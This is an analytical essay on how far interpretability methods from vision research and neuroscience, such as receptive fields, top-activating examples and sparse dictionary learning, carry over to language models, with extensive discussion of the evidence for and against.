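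CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, provided striking evidence that abstract features can be labelled. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units in CLIP's later layers that respond to a person or idea in several forms. One responds to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, to comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and to a picture of the written word "spider". The paper contrasts it with a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them. The Spider-Man unit more closely resembles a cell that neuroscientists had found in a human patient, which responded to photographs and sketches of Halle Berry and to her written name.

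The team found these units with the tools they already had. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work, reports that feature visualisation and collections of strongly activating images made most of the units studied readily interpretable. The labels also helped to predict the model's behaviour. A "finance" unit responds to both piggy banks and a string of dollar signs, and the researchers made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank by forcing that unit to fire. Olah told 80,000 Hours that about 5% of the last layer concerns geography, a share Olah would never have guessed.

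CLIP is a partial test of transfer, because the units are in the part of the model that processes images and detect words as shapes made of pixels. The results show that methods from vision can work on abstract content, but not that they can work on a model whose only input is text.

The labels for CLIP's units are also looser than "curve". Its Barack Obama unit responds a little to American flags and to Michelle Obama. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on whether a person can name a common theme, so one that responds to cats and cars is polysemantic, while one that responds to piggy banks and dollar signs is a finance unit. With curves, the team could check the theme by drawing new examples at measured angles. Olah mentions a mental health unit that responds to anxious faces, names of medicines and words such as "depression", which can't be varied along a comparable scale.

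### Why failure in brains might not predict failure in networks

Neuroscientists have used similar methods for decades without explaining how the brain thinks, and far more people study the brain than study circuits in neural networks. Olah told 80,000 Hours that this was a real reason for concern, but argued that neural networks are much easier to study than brains.

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists six reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return later to a network that has not changed. They have all the weights, whereas even a complete map of the brain's wiring would not give the strength of each connection. They can remove any unit, fix its activity or edit a single weight. They can generate an input from scratch to find out what activates a unit. They can all study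 the same network, while every brain is different and the experimenter soon loses access to it. A convolutional network also applies the same unit at every position in a picture, so there are far fewer distinct units to examine. Early vision in InceptionV1 has about 1,000 of them, compared with about 150 million cells in the human primary visual cortex.

A researcher who has a language model's weights can record its activations, inspect those weights, intervene on the model and study the same model as other researchers. The other two advantages are weaker for language models. A transformer also applies the same units at every token, but a large one has many more distinct units than InceptionV1. Generating inputs from scratch is harder with text because a program can't change a word in small steps, as it can the brightness of a pixel.

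How reassuring this comparison is depends on why neuroscience has progressed slowly. If the main obstacle was a lack of data, full access to a network removes it. But Barack and Krakauer think the problem is the kind of explanation neuroscientists use. If so, recording every unit would not turn a catalogue of detectors into an account of thought. Full access does let researchers find out more quickly who is right, because they can edit a proposed circuit and see whether the model behaves as predicted.

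Size is another difficulty. In 2021 the largest circuit the team had carefully understood was the one with 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, millions of times as many. Olah gave 80,000 Hours several reasons for optimism. Features often become crisper as models improve. Researchers might find larger structures, comparable to tissues in the body, and examine closely only the parts that matter for safety. Society might also pay thousands of people to do the work. Finally, recurring patterns save effort, as with the curve detectors, which are rotated copies of one another. Understanding one explains the rest, which made the circuit about 50 times simpler.

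That last saving depends largely on working with images. A curve can appear in a photograph at any angle, so a classifier benefits from having the same detector in many orientations. Text has no obvious equivalent of rotation. The circuit that best demonstrates the method may therefore have been unusually easy to understand for a reason that does not apply to language.

### What supporters would have to concede

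Features may turn out not to be discrete. The curve detectors hint at this, since orientation varies continuously and the ten units sample it at only ten points. Gorton's method found directions for more orientations, and there may be no correct number. One could instead describe orientation as a position on a ring. CLIP may be another case. It often recognises that a photograph shows San Francisco, but OpenAI's team found no unit for the city and no combination of units for ideas such as "California" and "city". They suggested that the information might lie along a direction or on "some other more complex manifold", meaning a curved surface in activity space. If many concepts are like this, supporters would have to give up the claim that features are the fundamental elements of a network. A list of directions could still be useful, but the same weights might then divide into different circuits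 depending on which list a researcher chose.

The case for universality was always the weakest. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several image classifiers, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, but called this evidence anecdotal. Olah later told 80,000 Hours that features differ more between models in later layers, which hold more abstract content. *Zoom In* accepts that the programme could survive without universality, but researchers would then have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year", which has not happened.

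Some models may lack readable features. Olah noted that models trained by trial and error to play Atari games seemed to learn few meaningful ones, which suggests that agents may be hard to study this way. Later evidence is more encouraging. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah cited work by Jacob Hilton in which features became more interpretable as the training data grew more varied. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes an experiment in which Hilton and others removed features from a game-playing agent and made it blind to one kind of enemy without damaging its other abilities. Readable features may depend on varied training, in which case general language models would be more likely to have them than agents trained on a narrow task.

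An incomplete catalogue of features would matter most in safety work. Finding a feature for deception teaches a researcher something even if thousands of other features remain unknown. But to show that a model is not deceiving anyone, the researcher must know that the catalogue is missing nothing relevant. Olah described a series of fallback goals to 80,000 Hours. The most ambitious is to understand everything in a powerful model, and a lesser one is to understand a single part well enough to tell whether the model is being manipulative. The most modest is to catch some problems some of the time, and it is the only one researchers could pursue without knowing how much they had missed.

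## The case that the methods were already weak in vision

Critics and supporters of features and circuits tend to agree that the study of receptive fields explained vision fairly well, but they disagree about how far that success extends. Some researchers doubt that it explained vision well in the first place. If they are right, disappointing results on language models don't necessarily mean that the methods transferred poorly, because the methods may have explained less about vision than people thought.

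### How much of visual cortex the standard model explains

Hubel and Wiesel recorded in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. By the early 2000s neuroscientists widely accepted a model of V1 cells. The model multiplies the brightness at each point of an image by a weight and adds up the results. These weights make up the cell's receptive field. The model then sets negative totals to zero, squares the rest and scales the answer according to the activity of neighbouring cells.

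Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated how much of V1 this model accounts for. They multiplied the share of cells that experiments had sampled adequately by the share of the variation in cells' responses to natural scenes that models could explain. Olshausen's lecture slides, *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, put the share of cells at 40%. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), a review to which Olshausen contributed, put the share of variation at 30 to 40%. The product is 12 to 16%, which leaves about 85% of V1's function unexplained.

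Most of the missing cells are ones that seldom fire. An experimenter lowers an electrode into the cortex and listens for spikes, so tends to find cells that fire often. Estimates of the brain's energy use suggest that cells in the cortex average only about one spike a second, but many studies report background rates well above that. Olshausen's slides illustrate the effect with an exponential distribution of firing rates, in which low rates are common and high ones rare. If the average is one spike a second and the experimenter notices only cells that fire faster than this, the experimenter misses 63% of the cells, and the remaining 37% average two spikes a second. Olshausen estimated that experiments miss 50 to 60% of V1's cells because of low firing rates, another 5 to 10% because the spikes are too small to detect, and 5 to 10% because the cells don't respond to what the experimenter shows.

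The choice of stimuli creates another bias. A patch of eight pixels by eight, with 64 shades of grey, has 2<sup>384</sup> possible versions, so nobody can try them all. A few spots and bars would be enough to predict the response to any picture if cells simply added up their inputs, but V1 cells don't, so a model built from bars and gratings may fail on a natural scene. Olshausen asks whether simple, complex and hypercomplex cells are real categories or a result of stimulating cells with bars of light.

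A model can match a visual cell's tuning curve and still predict its responses to more complex stimuli poorly. Carandini and colleagues describe a model of complex cells in cats that predicted a cell's preferred orientation to within about 3.6 degrees. For most of the cells, however, its predictions of responses to complex stimuli such as natural images were far less accurate than the noise in the recordings allowed.

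The 85% figure is rough because multiplying the two shares treats every unsampled cell as wholly unexplained, though some may behave just like the familiar ones. Noise is a smaller worry because conventional models still explain only about 40% of the variation that remains after another section of the review excludes the part no model could predict. Olshausen's co-authors did not all share this pessimism. Nobody had yet built a model that included most of the known complications, such as the suppression of a cell by stimuli outside its receptive field, and tested it on films of natural scenes. The contributors also agreed that a workable model should contain at least one receptive field. The low scores may therefore reflect incomplete models more than a flaw in the idea of receptive fields.

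The review's figures also fall from one stage of the visual system to the next. A model of one retinal cell explained 81% of the variation in its response. The figure was about 40% in V1 and about 10% in V4, an area further along the visual pathway. The comparison isn't fair because the retinal cell saw only a flickering spot and the unpublished V4 study ignored the timing of responses. Even so, receptive-field models seem to have explained much less at later stages of vision, well before anyone applied similar methods to language. That supports the claim that the methods were weak in vision, but it also fits the rival claim that they suit simple content better than abstract content.

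### Larger samples

The Allen Institute for Brain Science later addressed the sampling problem by showing the same systematic set of stimuli to 243 awake mice and recording from nearly 60,000 cells across six visual areas and four layers of cortex. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* contrasts this approach with much of the foundational work, in which experimenters adjusted the stimuli by hand to suit each cell. That procedure almost guarantees that a cell will look like a detector of something. According to Technology Networks' *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought*, fewer than 10% of the cells in the survey fitted the textbook model.

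The textbook model came largely from cats and monkeys, and mice may see differently. Michael Buice, a researcher at the institute, conceded this but said the team wanted to learn how the cortex computes in general, with vision as one example. The result is therefore strong evidence against a universal model of visual cortex, but weaker evidence against Hubel and Wiesel's account of the animals they studied.

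More recent work on macaque monkeys points the other way. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 cells in V1 and 205 in V4 using "digital twins", networks trained to predict how each cell responds to a picture. They used the twins to choose, from 1.2 million photographs, the 15 that should excite each cell most and the 15 that should excite it least. A language model condensed written descriptions of these photographs into a short account of what the cell responds to, and an image generator drew new pictures from that account. For more than 96% of the cells in each area, the new pictures raised the predicted response above the 95th percentile of responses to natural images. Randomly chosen photographs did so for about 10% of cells. Accounts of what suppresses a cell worked for 97.6% of cells in V4 but only 56% in V1.

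This result is striking for V4, where earlier models had done so badly, and it suggests that biased sampling can also make a cell seem less interpretable than it is. Lad and colleagues point out that a study with a few hundred stimuli may never include the one that excites a cell most, so the cell will seem to have no clear meaning. However, the new pictures were not tested on living cells. The same twin was used to select the photographs and evaluate the results, so an error in the twin could affect both the description and its test. The test also concerns extreme responses. A description can identify pictures that strongly excite a cell and still fail to predict its response to an ordinary scene, and Olshausen and Field wanted models to make that prediction.

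### A chip that engineers already understand

It is hard to tell which methods give misleading results about V1 because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and Commodore 64. The Visual6502 group had already photographed the chip, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, and built a simulator accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal.

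They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Of the transistors, 1,565 made no difference when disabled, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped only one or two. The chip's transistors form general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add numbers, so none is specific to a game. But a neuroscientist who found one that only Donkey Kong needed might call it a Donkey Kong transistor.

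An invented example shows how the mistake arises. Suppose that one transistor carries a digit to the next column when the chip adds binary numbers. During start-up, one game adds 3 and 5, and another adds 2 and 4. In binary, the first sum is 011 + 101, which requires carrying. Without the transistor, the chip gets 110 (6) instead of 1000 (8). The second sum, 010 + 100, requires no carrying, so the chip still gets the correct answer, 110 (6). Disabling the transistor therefore breaks only the first game, even though the transistor's job isn't specific to that game.

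Tuning curves were just as misleading. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike and plotted the number of spikes against the brightness of the last pixel sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. But because they knew what the chip's parts do, they could tell that none of the five tuned transistors they present is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably appeared because the transistors' activity and the screen's brightness both differed between stages of the game.

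Studying all the transistors together helped only a little. Jonas and Kording summarised the whole chip's activity over time as six patterns, then compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the clock that keeps the chip's parts in step, and one followed a signal that indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. These matches are correct, but they don't explain how the chip carries out an instruction. This casts some doubt on the hope, which Zou and colleagues share, that patterns of activity across a whole layer will succeed where detectors failed.

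The study also weakens the argument that full access makes artificial networks much easier to understand than brains. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram, noise-free recordings and the freedom to disable any part, but their results fell well short of what an engineering student learns about a processor. However, they only studied the chip as it started three games, and did not run simpler programs that would isolate one operation. They thought disabling transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. Olah and colleagues did something closer to this when they drew curves at chosen angles and followed the weights of the units that responded.

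Parts of a processor are also harder to label than parts of an image classifier, because the same transistor serves whatever program is in memory, whether a game or a spreadsheet. A classifier performs one task with fixed weights, so its units are more likely to keep one meaning. A language model may fall between the two, since its weights are fixed but its instructions change what it does.

### Selective units and important units

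The transistors tuned to brightness had little to do with brightness, and selective responses can be similarly misleading in image classifiers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured class selectivity, which is high when a unit responds much more to one class of picture, such as cats, than to the others. They found that class selectivity was a poor predictor of how important a unit was to the network's task, even though high selectivity makes a unit look like a detector.

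Morcos and colleagues also compared networks that generalise, meaning they do well on pictures outside their training data, with networks that only memorise. They varied the amount of memorising by training networks on data with different proportions of incorrect labels. The networks that generalised better relied less on any single direction in their activity space. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales units' activity during training, discouraged this reliance, partly by making units less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that a network may not need selective units to perform well.

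A unit can be highly selective without being important to the network. Suppose one unit responds only to cats, while twenty others respond somewhat more to cats than to dogs. Together the twenty may identify nearly every cat, so removing the first unit changes little. A researcher looking for units that are easy to label will still pick the first one and may present it as how the network recognises cats.

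This is a serious problem for any method that infers a unit's role from the pictures that activate it most. It is less serious if researchers then remove the unit and look closely at the errors. A unit may be essential for a small group of pictures but barely affect overall accuracy.

Looking for directions instead of units only partly addresses the findings of Morcos and colleagues. They found that networks which generalize well rely less on single directions, and they count a combination of units as a single direction, so this finding applies to combinations too. But their result on class selectivity is about individual units, so a direction that a sparse autoencoder finds might still be both selective and important.

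### What people learn from a unit's favourite pictures

Labels could still be useful if they helped people predict what a unit will respond to. Borowski and others devised a test of this in 2021. A participant sees pictures that activate a unit most and pictures that activate it least, then decides which of two new pictures also activates it strongly. Someone guessing would be right half the time. Zimmermann and others later ran the test on 720 units from nine models. Participants were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 80% for ViT-B/32, a transformer that processes images. More capable models did not necessarily have more interpretable units.

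Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that some participants succeeded by elimination. The pictures that activate a unit least show what it does not respond to, which may be enough to rule out one of the two choices. To test this, they replaced the most activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which reveal little or nothing about the unit. If elimination didn't help, participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

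ResNet-50 scores 23 points above its new baseline, the score achievable by elimination, and ViT-B/32 scores about 26 points above its own, so the ranking reverses. Even after this correction, participants learned a good deal from the most activating pictures, but researchers who compared models by their raw scores may have drawn the wrong conclusions.

Colin and colleagues designed two tests that participants cannot solve by elimination and applied them to six vision transformers. They took features from sparse autoencoders so that polysemantic units would not spoil the comparison. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made by feature visualisation, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heat maps showing where in each photograph it is active. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others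 described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. After quality checks, about 13,400 responses from 377 people remained.

The score for a click depends on how active the feature is at that spot compared with the rest of the photograph. A spot with exactly the average activity scores 50, and the most active spot scores 100. Suppose 70% of the photograph is below the average. A click on a spot more active than 85% of the photograph scores 75, because 85% is halfway between 70% and 100%. This puts features active in one small area on the same scale as features active almost everywhere.

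| Model | Trained on | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled pictures | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | pictures alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | pictures and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | pictures and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

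The last four are foundation models, which developers train broadly and then adapt to many tasks. All four did worse than ViT-B, an older kind of model of the same size. This comparison gives little support to Olah's hope that features would become crisper as models improved. The scores also did not correlate with performance on any of the tasks that Colin and colleagues examined, so the results don't support the idea that models must become harder to read as they become more capable.

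Even the lowest click score is well above 50, so the features are far from meaningless to people. More troubling, participants were most confident about DINOv2, whose features gave the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions. A researcher who feels sure of a label after looking through a page of strongly activating photographs may therefore still be wrong. Participants also saw all three kinds of evidence together, so there is no way to tell how much the synthetic images contributed.

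Features were easier to interpret in models whose features are active in small, compact areas and whose representations match the broad categories people use. Six models are too few to establish this firmly, and a test that asks people to click a location may favour compact features. But the descriptions, which don't depend on clicking, followed the same pattern. If this pattern holds, these methods work best on concrete things in particular places, even in models that only process images.

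### One kind of evidence or several

In most of these failures, a researcher infers the role of a cell, transistor or unit only from what accompanies its activity. Olah and colleagues instead combined seven arguments for curve detectors, including what the units' weights compute and which later units use the result. A transistor tuned to brightness would have failed such an examination, because its wiring leads to parts of the chip with no direct connection to brightness.

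Supporters can therefore reply that the problem is relying on one kind of evidence, and that receptive fields and strongly activating pictures are useful when other tests back them up. Jonas and Kording's own standard favours this reply. They suggest that we understand part of a system when we can describe its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other so accurately that an artificial part could replace it. The artificial curve detectors that Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built come close to meeting this standard.

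The reply succeeds for curve detectors, but much of the criticism still stands. The seven arguments cover only ten units in an early layer, and they took a great deal of work. Researchers have usually had far less evidence for the more abstract units in the same network, and for most labelled units they have had little beyond the pictures that activate them. A language-model feature labelled from a list of strongly activating texts should therefore be compared with an image unit labelled from a page of photographs. Comparing it with the curve detectors would make the move to language look more damaging than it was.

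## Did work on vision shape the methods used on language models?

Work on vision shaped several of the main methods that researchers use on language models, but far from all of them. Top-activating examples, saliency maps and sparse dictionaries came from work on images or visual cortex, while probes, word-vector geometry and the analysis of attention came from research on language. The catalogue of labelled units came from both fields.

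Sorting the methods this way requires knowing which were borrowed from vision research and which only resemble it. Borrowing is documented if researchers cite the earlier work as their source, or if the same people brought the method from one field to the other. Two methods can also be similar without any borrowing, because almost anyone studying a large network would try them.

### Two communities

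Researchers were studying the internals of language models well before Olah's circuits programme extended to them. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) find focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural models from as early as 2016. These researchers had their own workshop by 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added a track on the subject to its main conference.

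Machine learning as a whole paid more attention to images than to language. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, cited CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited any ACL (computational linguistics) conference. The count doesn't show where any one method came from, but vision's greater influence helps explain how a group of researchers trained in vision could enter language research with their own tools and little knowledge of the existing ones.

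According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, work on vision did shape the methods used on language models. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, then the dominant interpretability method in computer vision. In 2021 the programme switched from images to language, where others were already pursuing aims that had been new in computer vision. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field, drawn by arguments about the dangers of AI, and until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums that established researchers didn't read. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the 2018 workshop, welcomed Zou and colleagues' work on representations but complained that it ignored about five years of research on the same topics.

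### Examples, saliency maps and catalogues

To find a unit's top-activating examples, a researcher ranks a large collection of inputs by how strongly the unit responds to each. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* describes this as basically what Hubel and Wiesel did in 1959. The resemblance is imperfect, since a ranking can only find what is already in the collection, while Hubel and Wiesel could make a new stimulus whenever a cell surprised them. The documented influence starts with Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus's 2013 work on image classifiers. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites that work for the practice of visualising a feature through its top-activating inputs, and applies the practice to BERT, an early language model.

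Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affected a classifier's answer, often by calculating how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. From 2016 onwards, language researchers occasionally borrowed the method, scoring words instead of pixels. This borrowing is also documented, but saliency maps were never the main tool in language research. Researchers in the circuits tradition, who had contrasted their approach with saliency maps, have since adopted gradient-based versions of the method.

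The unit-by-unit catalogue has two origins. Language researchers had been linking single units to sentiment, syntax and bias since 2017, and many checked the links by intervening on the units. Olah's group brought its own version from its work on the vision model InceptionV1. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write that a sense of which features to expect at each depth had been a powerful tool in their vision work, and that they wanted the same for language models.

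Elhage and colleagues reported that their approach had worked poorly on the MLP layers of language models and that this seemed to be a major obstacle to further progress. Despite significant effort, they had learned very little about the first MLP layer of any model. Too many units were polysemantic, a problem they knew from vision but found "especially severe" in transformer language models.

They responded by changing the model. In a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, each unit's input is multiplied by a share between 0 and 1, and the shares across the layer add up to 1. Because the shares grow exponentially with the inputs, strong units suppress weak ones. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) pass through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature therefore keeps more of its strength in a single unit than spread over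 four.

To test the change, evaluators who didn't know which model a unit came from spent a minute or two reading about 20 snippets of text that strongly activated it. They marked the unit as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35% to about 60%. In a 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

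With SoLU, Elhage and colleagues found units they could not find before. Some units in early layers respond to the word "die" only in German, or only in Dutch or Afrikaans. One in a middle layer responds to numbers only when they count people. But SoLU at first made models perform like ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a step that rescales the layer's activity fixed this, apparently in part by restoring features that were spread thinly over many units and making those features even harder to find. Elhage and colleagues also lost confidence in their test, and later added a note that the examples that activate a unit most show only whether it has one meaning when it is strongly active.

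People who had used this method from vision on both image and language models report that it did worse on language. They did not run the same test on an image classifier, so the comparison rests on their experience rather than a measurement.

### Sparse dictionaries

Trouble with single units led researchers to sparse dictionaries, which have the clearest line of descent from the study of visual cortex. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked why simple cells have the receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel found. They treated a patch of an image as a sum of patterns from a dictionary, each multiplied by a coefficient, and conjectured that any natural image needs only a few patterns from a large set. Their program looked for the dictionary that minimised this cost:

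E = Σ (image − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The φᵢ are the patterns and the aᵢ are their coefficients. The first term adds up the squared error at every pixel. The second is a penalty that grows as activity spreads over more coefficients. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) as the function S and got similar results with all three.

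Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, taken from ten photographs of natural scenes. Most of the patterns became small, oriented bars and edges at different positions and scales. When they mapped each coefficient's response with single spots, much as Hubel and Wiesel had mapped cells, the receptive fields resembled those of simple cells. Principal component analysis gave patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly didn't resemble the receptive fields of any known cells in the cortex.

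Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, minimise a cost of the same form:

L = Σ (activity − Σ cᵢfᵢ)² + α Σ |cᵢ|

| | Olshausen and Field | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the sum rebuilds | A patch of a photograph | A vector of a language model's activity |
| Dictionary | Patterns φᵢ | Feature directions fᵢ |
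| Error term | Squared error | Squared error |
| Sparsity term | λ times the sum of S(aᵢ/σ) | α times the sum of the coefficients |
| Coefficients | Positive or negative | Zero or positive |
| How the program finds them | A separate search for each patch | One pass through a trained encoder |

If S is |x|, the two costs are the same, with α in place of λ/σ. Cunningham and colleagues drew on this earlier work. They describe their problem as equivalent to sparse dictionary learning and credit a follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997). That paper concentrates on dictionaries with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, the kind needed for superposition.

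A made-up layer of two units shows what the penalty does. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the layer's activity is (3, 4). The program could rebuild this exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. With α at 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second, so the program chooses the second, which has only one active feature. It can do slightly better by using 4.95 instead of 5, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. Features found this way therefore tend to come out a little too weak, a flaw that researchers call shrinkage.

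The main change since 1996 is in how the program finds the coefficients. Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best combination of patterns for each patch, so the coefficient of one pattern depended on which overlapping patterns were also used. A sparse autoencoder's encoder calculates all the coefficients at once, each independently of the others. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), an encoder that only measured how far the activity (3, 4) extends along each direction would output 3, 4 and 5, and the sum would be (6, 8), twice the correct answer. Training has to find weights and thresholds that produce coefficients close to those the search would have found.

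In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried several of the older search methods before they chose an encoder, partly because of scale. They trained on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 units, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 features, whereas the 1996 program settled after about 400,000 presentations of image patches. Their other reason was that a powerful search might recover features that the model itself cannot extract. An encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at extracting features.

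The way researchers checked their results also changed. Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with recordings from real cells, which nobody had used to train the program. Bricken and colleagues had no equivalent data, and reported that they had not found a satisfactory single measure of whether their autoencoder was working. They relied on checking what activated each feature and how the feature affected the model's output.

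The mathematics came from vision, where its assumptions also had more support. According to *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (2024), Bricken and colleagues assume that a token's vector is a sum of concepts, that there are far more concepts than dimensions, and that only a few concepts are present at a time. Olshausen and Field considered their result unsurprising because natural images contain small, oriented structures. Their success was with the simplest visual content, and they left explaining the more complex responses at later stages of the visual pathway as a challenge. For language models, Bricken and colleagues acknowledged a limited understanding of which features exist and drew on examples that suggested sparsity.

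Language researchers were already using sparse dictionaries in the 2010s on word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words, so the method did not go straight from visual cortex to today's models. One such decomposition writes "apple" as 0.09 "dessert", 0.11 "organism", 0.16 "fruit" and 0.22 "mobile and IT", with the rest under "other". Yun and colleagues, who included Olshausen, then applied non-negative sparse coding to BERT. They had found its individual dimensions meaningless, but one element of their dictionary responded to "left" as a verb. In the input layer it did not separate the verb from other uses of the word, but by the fourth layer it did so almost completely.

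### Methods that came from language research

In the early 2010s, researchers found that subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a direction that roughly represents gender. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors to this kind of arithmetic. Zou and colleagues describe their method in terms taken from neuroscience, but subtracting a model's activations on a dishonest run from those on an honest one has a much closer precedent in word vectors. This approach, the main alternative to features and circuits, therefore draws at least as much on language research as on neuroscience.

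Probing also developed alongside language models. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activity. Like a tuning curve, it covers only the property that a researcher chose in advance, but there is no sign that probing borrowed this from tuning curves. Early probes suggested that lower layers encode more local properties, similar to findings on image classifiers. However, critics soon showed that some probes extracted more information from random vectors than from trained ones.

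Neither attention analysis nor the logit lens came from work on image classifiers. Attention analysis began in 2015 with machine translation, where researchers could see which words of the original sentence a model weighted most heavily as it wrote each word of the translation. Image classifiers of the time had no attention to inspect. The logit lens, from 2020, applies a model's final readout to an intermediate layer to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that both methods have been criticized for showing what information is present or where the model attends without establishing what causes the output.

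The most original work on attention came from the group that had previously worked on vision models. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) analysed small transformers without MLP layers. Each attention head has query, key, value and output matrices. In a one-layer model, combining the query and key matrices with the table that converts tokens to vectors gives a score for every pair of tokens, which indicates where the head will attend. Combining the value and output matrices with that table and the matrix that produces the model's output scores shows how attending to a given token would raise or lower the score of every possible next token. Researchers can calculate both results from the weights, without searching for inputs that activate part of the model.

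This approach led to the discovery of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given the text "A B A", an attention head in an earlier layer marks B as the token that came after A. At the second A, a later head attends to the token with that mark and raises the probability that B comes next. The group's ambition to read algorithms from weights came from its work on vision, but the technique depends on the structure of attention.

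The technique does not work on MLP layers. Their units output zero for negative sums, which breaks the chain of multiplications, so Elhage and colleagues concluded that they would have to work out what the units' activity encodes. The methods from vision were thus hard to apply to MLP layers, even though these are the part of a transformer most like an image classifier. The new technique worked on the attention layers, which are the least like one.

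### Neuroscience, connectionism or common sense

*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* makes a broader claim than this history of separate methods, arguing that the field inherited nearly everything from computational neuroscience and connectionism. Sharkey's list of inherited ideas includes even the idea that networks represent things, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones. In this account, the field has developed in waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that image classifiers contain interpretable structure, but the wave ended in a crisis over polysemantic units. The second began in 2022 with work on superposition and sparse dictionaries. Sharkey thinks it entered a crisis in 2025, partly because sparse dictionaries had given mixed results in practical use.

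If Sharkey is right about the first crisis, the field's trouble came partly from borrowing too little from neuroscience. Neuroscientists had been describing mixed selectivity since perhaps 1998. AI researchers seem to have first identified polysemantic units in 2016, and Olah began to stress the problem they posed in 2018. In this case, an old assumption about single cells misled people, though many neuroscientists had already given it up.

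A commenter on the post, who has a background in neuroscience, doubted that these ideas were ever specifically neuroscientific. Many date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when psychology, neuroscience and AI overlapped far more than they do now. Almost every science removes or boosts a part of a system to see what happens, so researchers would surely have thought of ablation without neuroscience. The commenter found some narrower parallels more convincing, such as reducing the activity of a population of neurons to a few dimensions and looking for cycles in it.

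This objection is strong against the claim about concepts and weaker against the claim about methods. People could think of removing a part without studying visual cortex, but the loss function that sparse autoencoders minimise can be traced through citations to a model of visual cortex. Sharkey concedes that one could equally well view the field as a branch of machine learning, and doubts that more familiarity with neuroscience would have saved it a great deal of time. Ideas from neuroscience also need not come from the study of vision. Of the ideas on Sharkey's list, the hierarchy is most closely tied to visual cortex, while the idea that representations can be spread out and overlaid owes more to connectionism.

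Interpretability researchers and neuroscientists are still in contact. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account of that year's Cosyne conference, describes a keynote in which Olah asked neuroscientists to help explain language models. The attendee thought the talk went over poorly because most scientists who want to study intelligent systems of any kind have left for AI, and those who remain want to understand animals and brains.

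### From language models back to images

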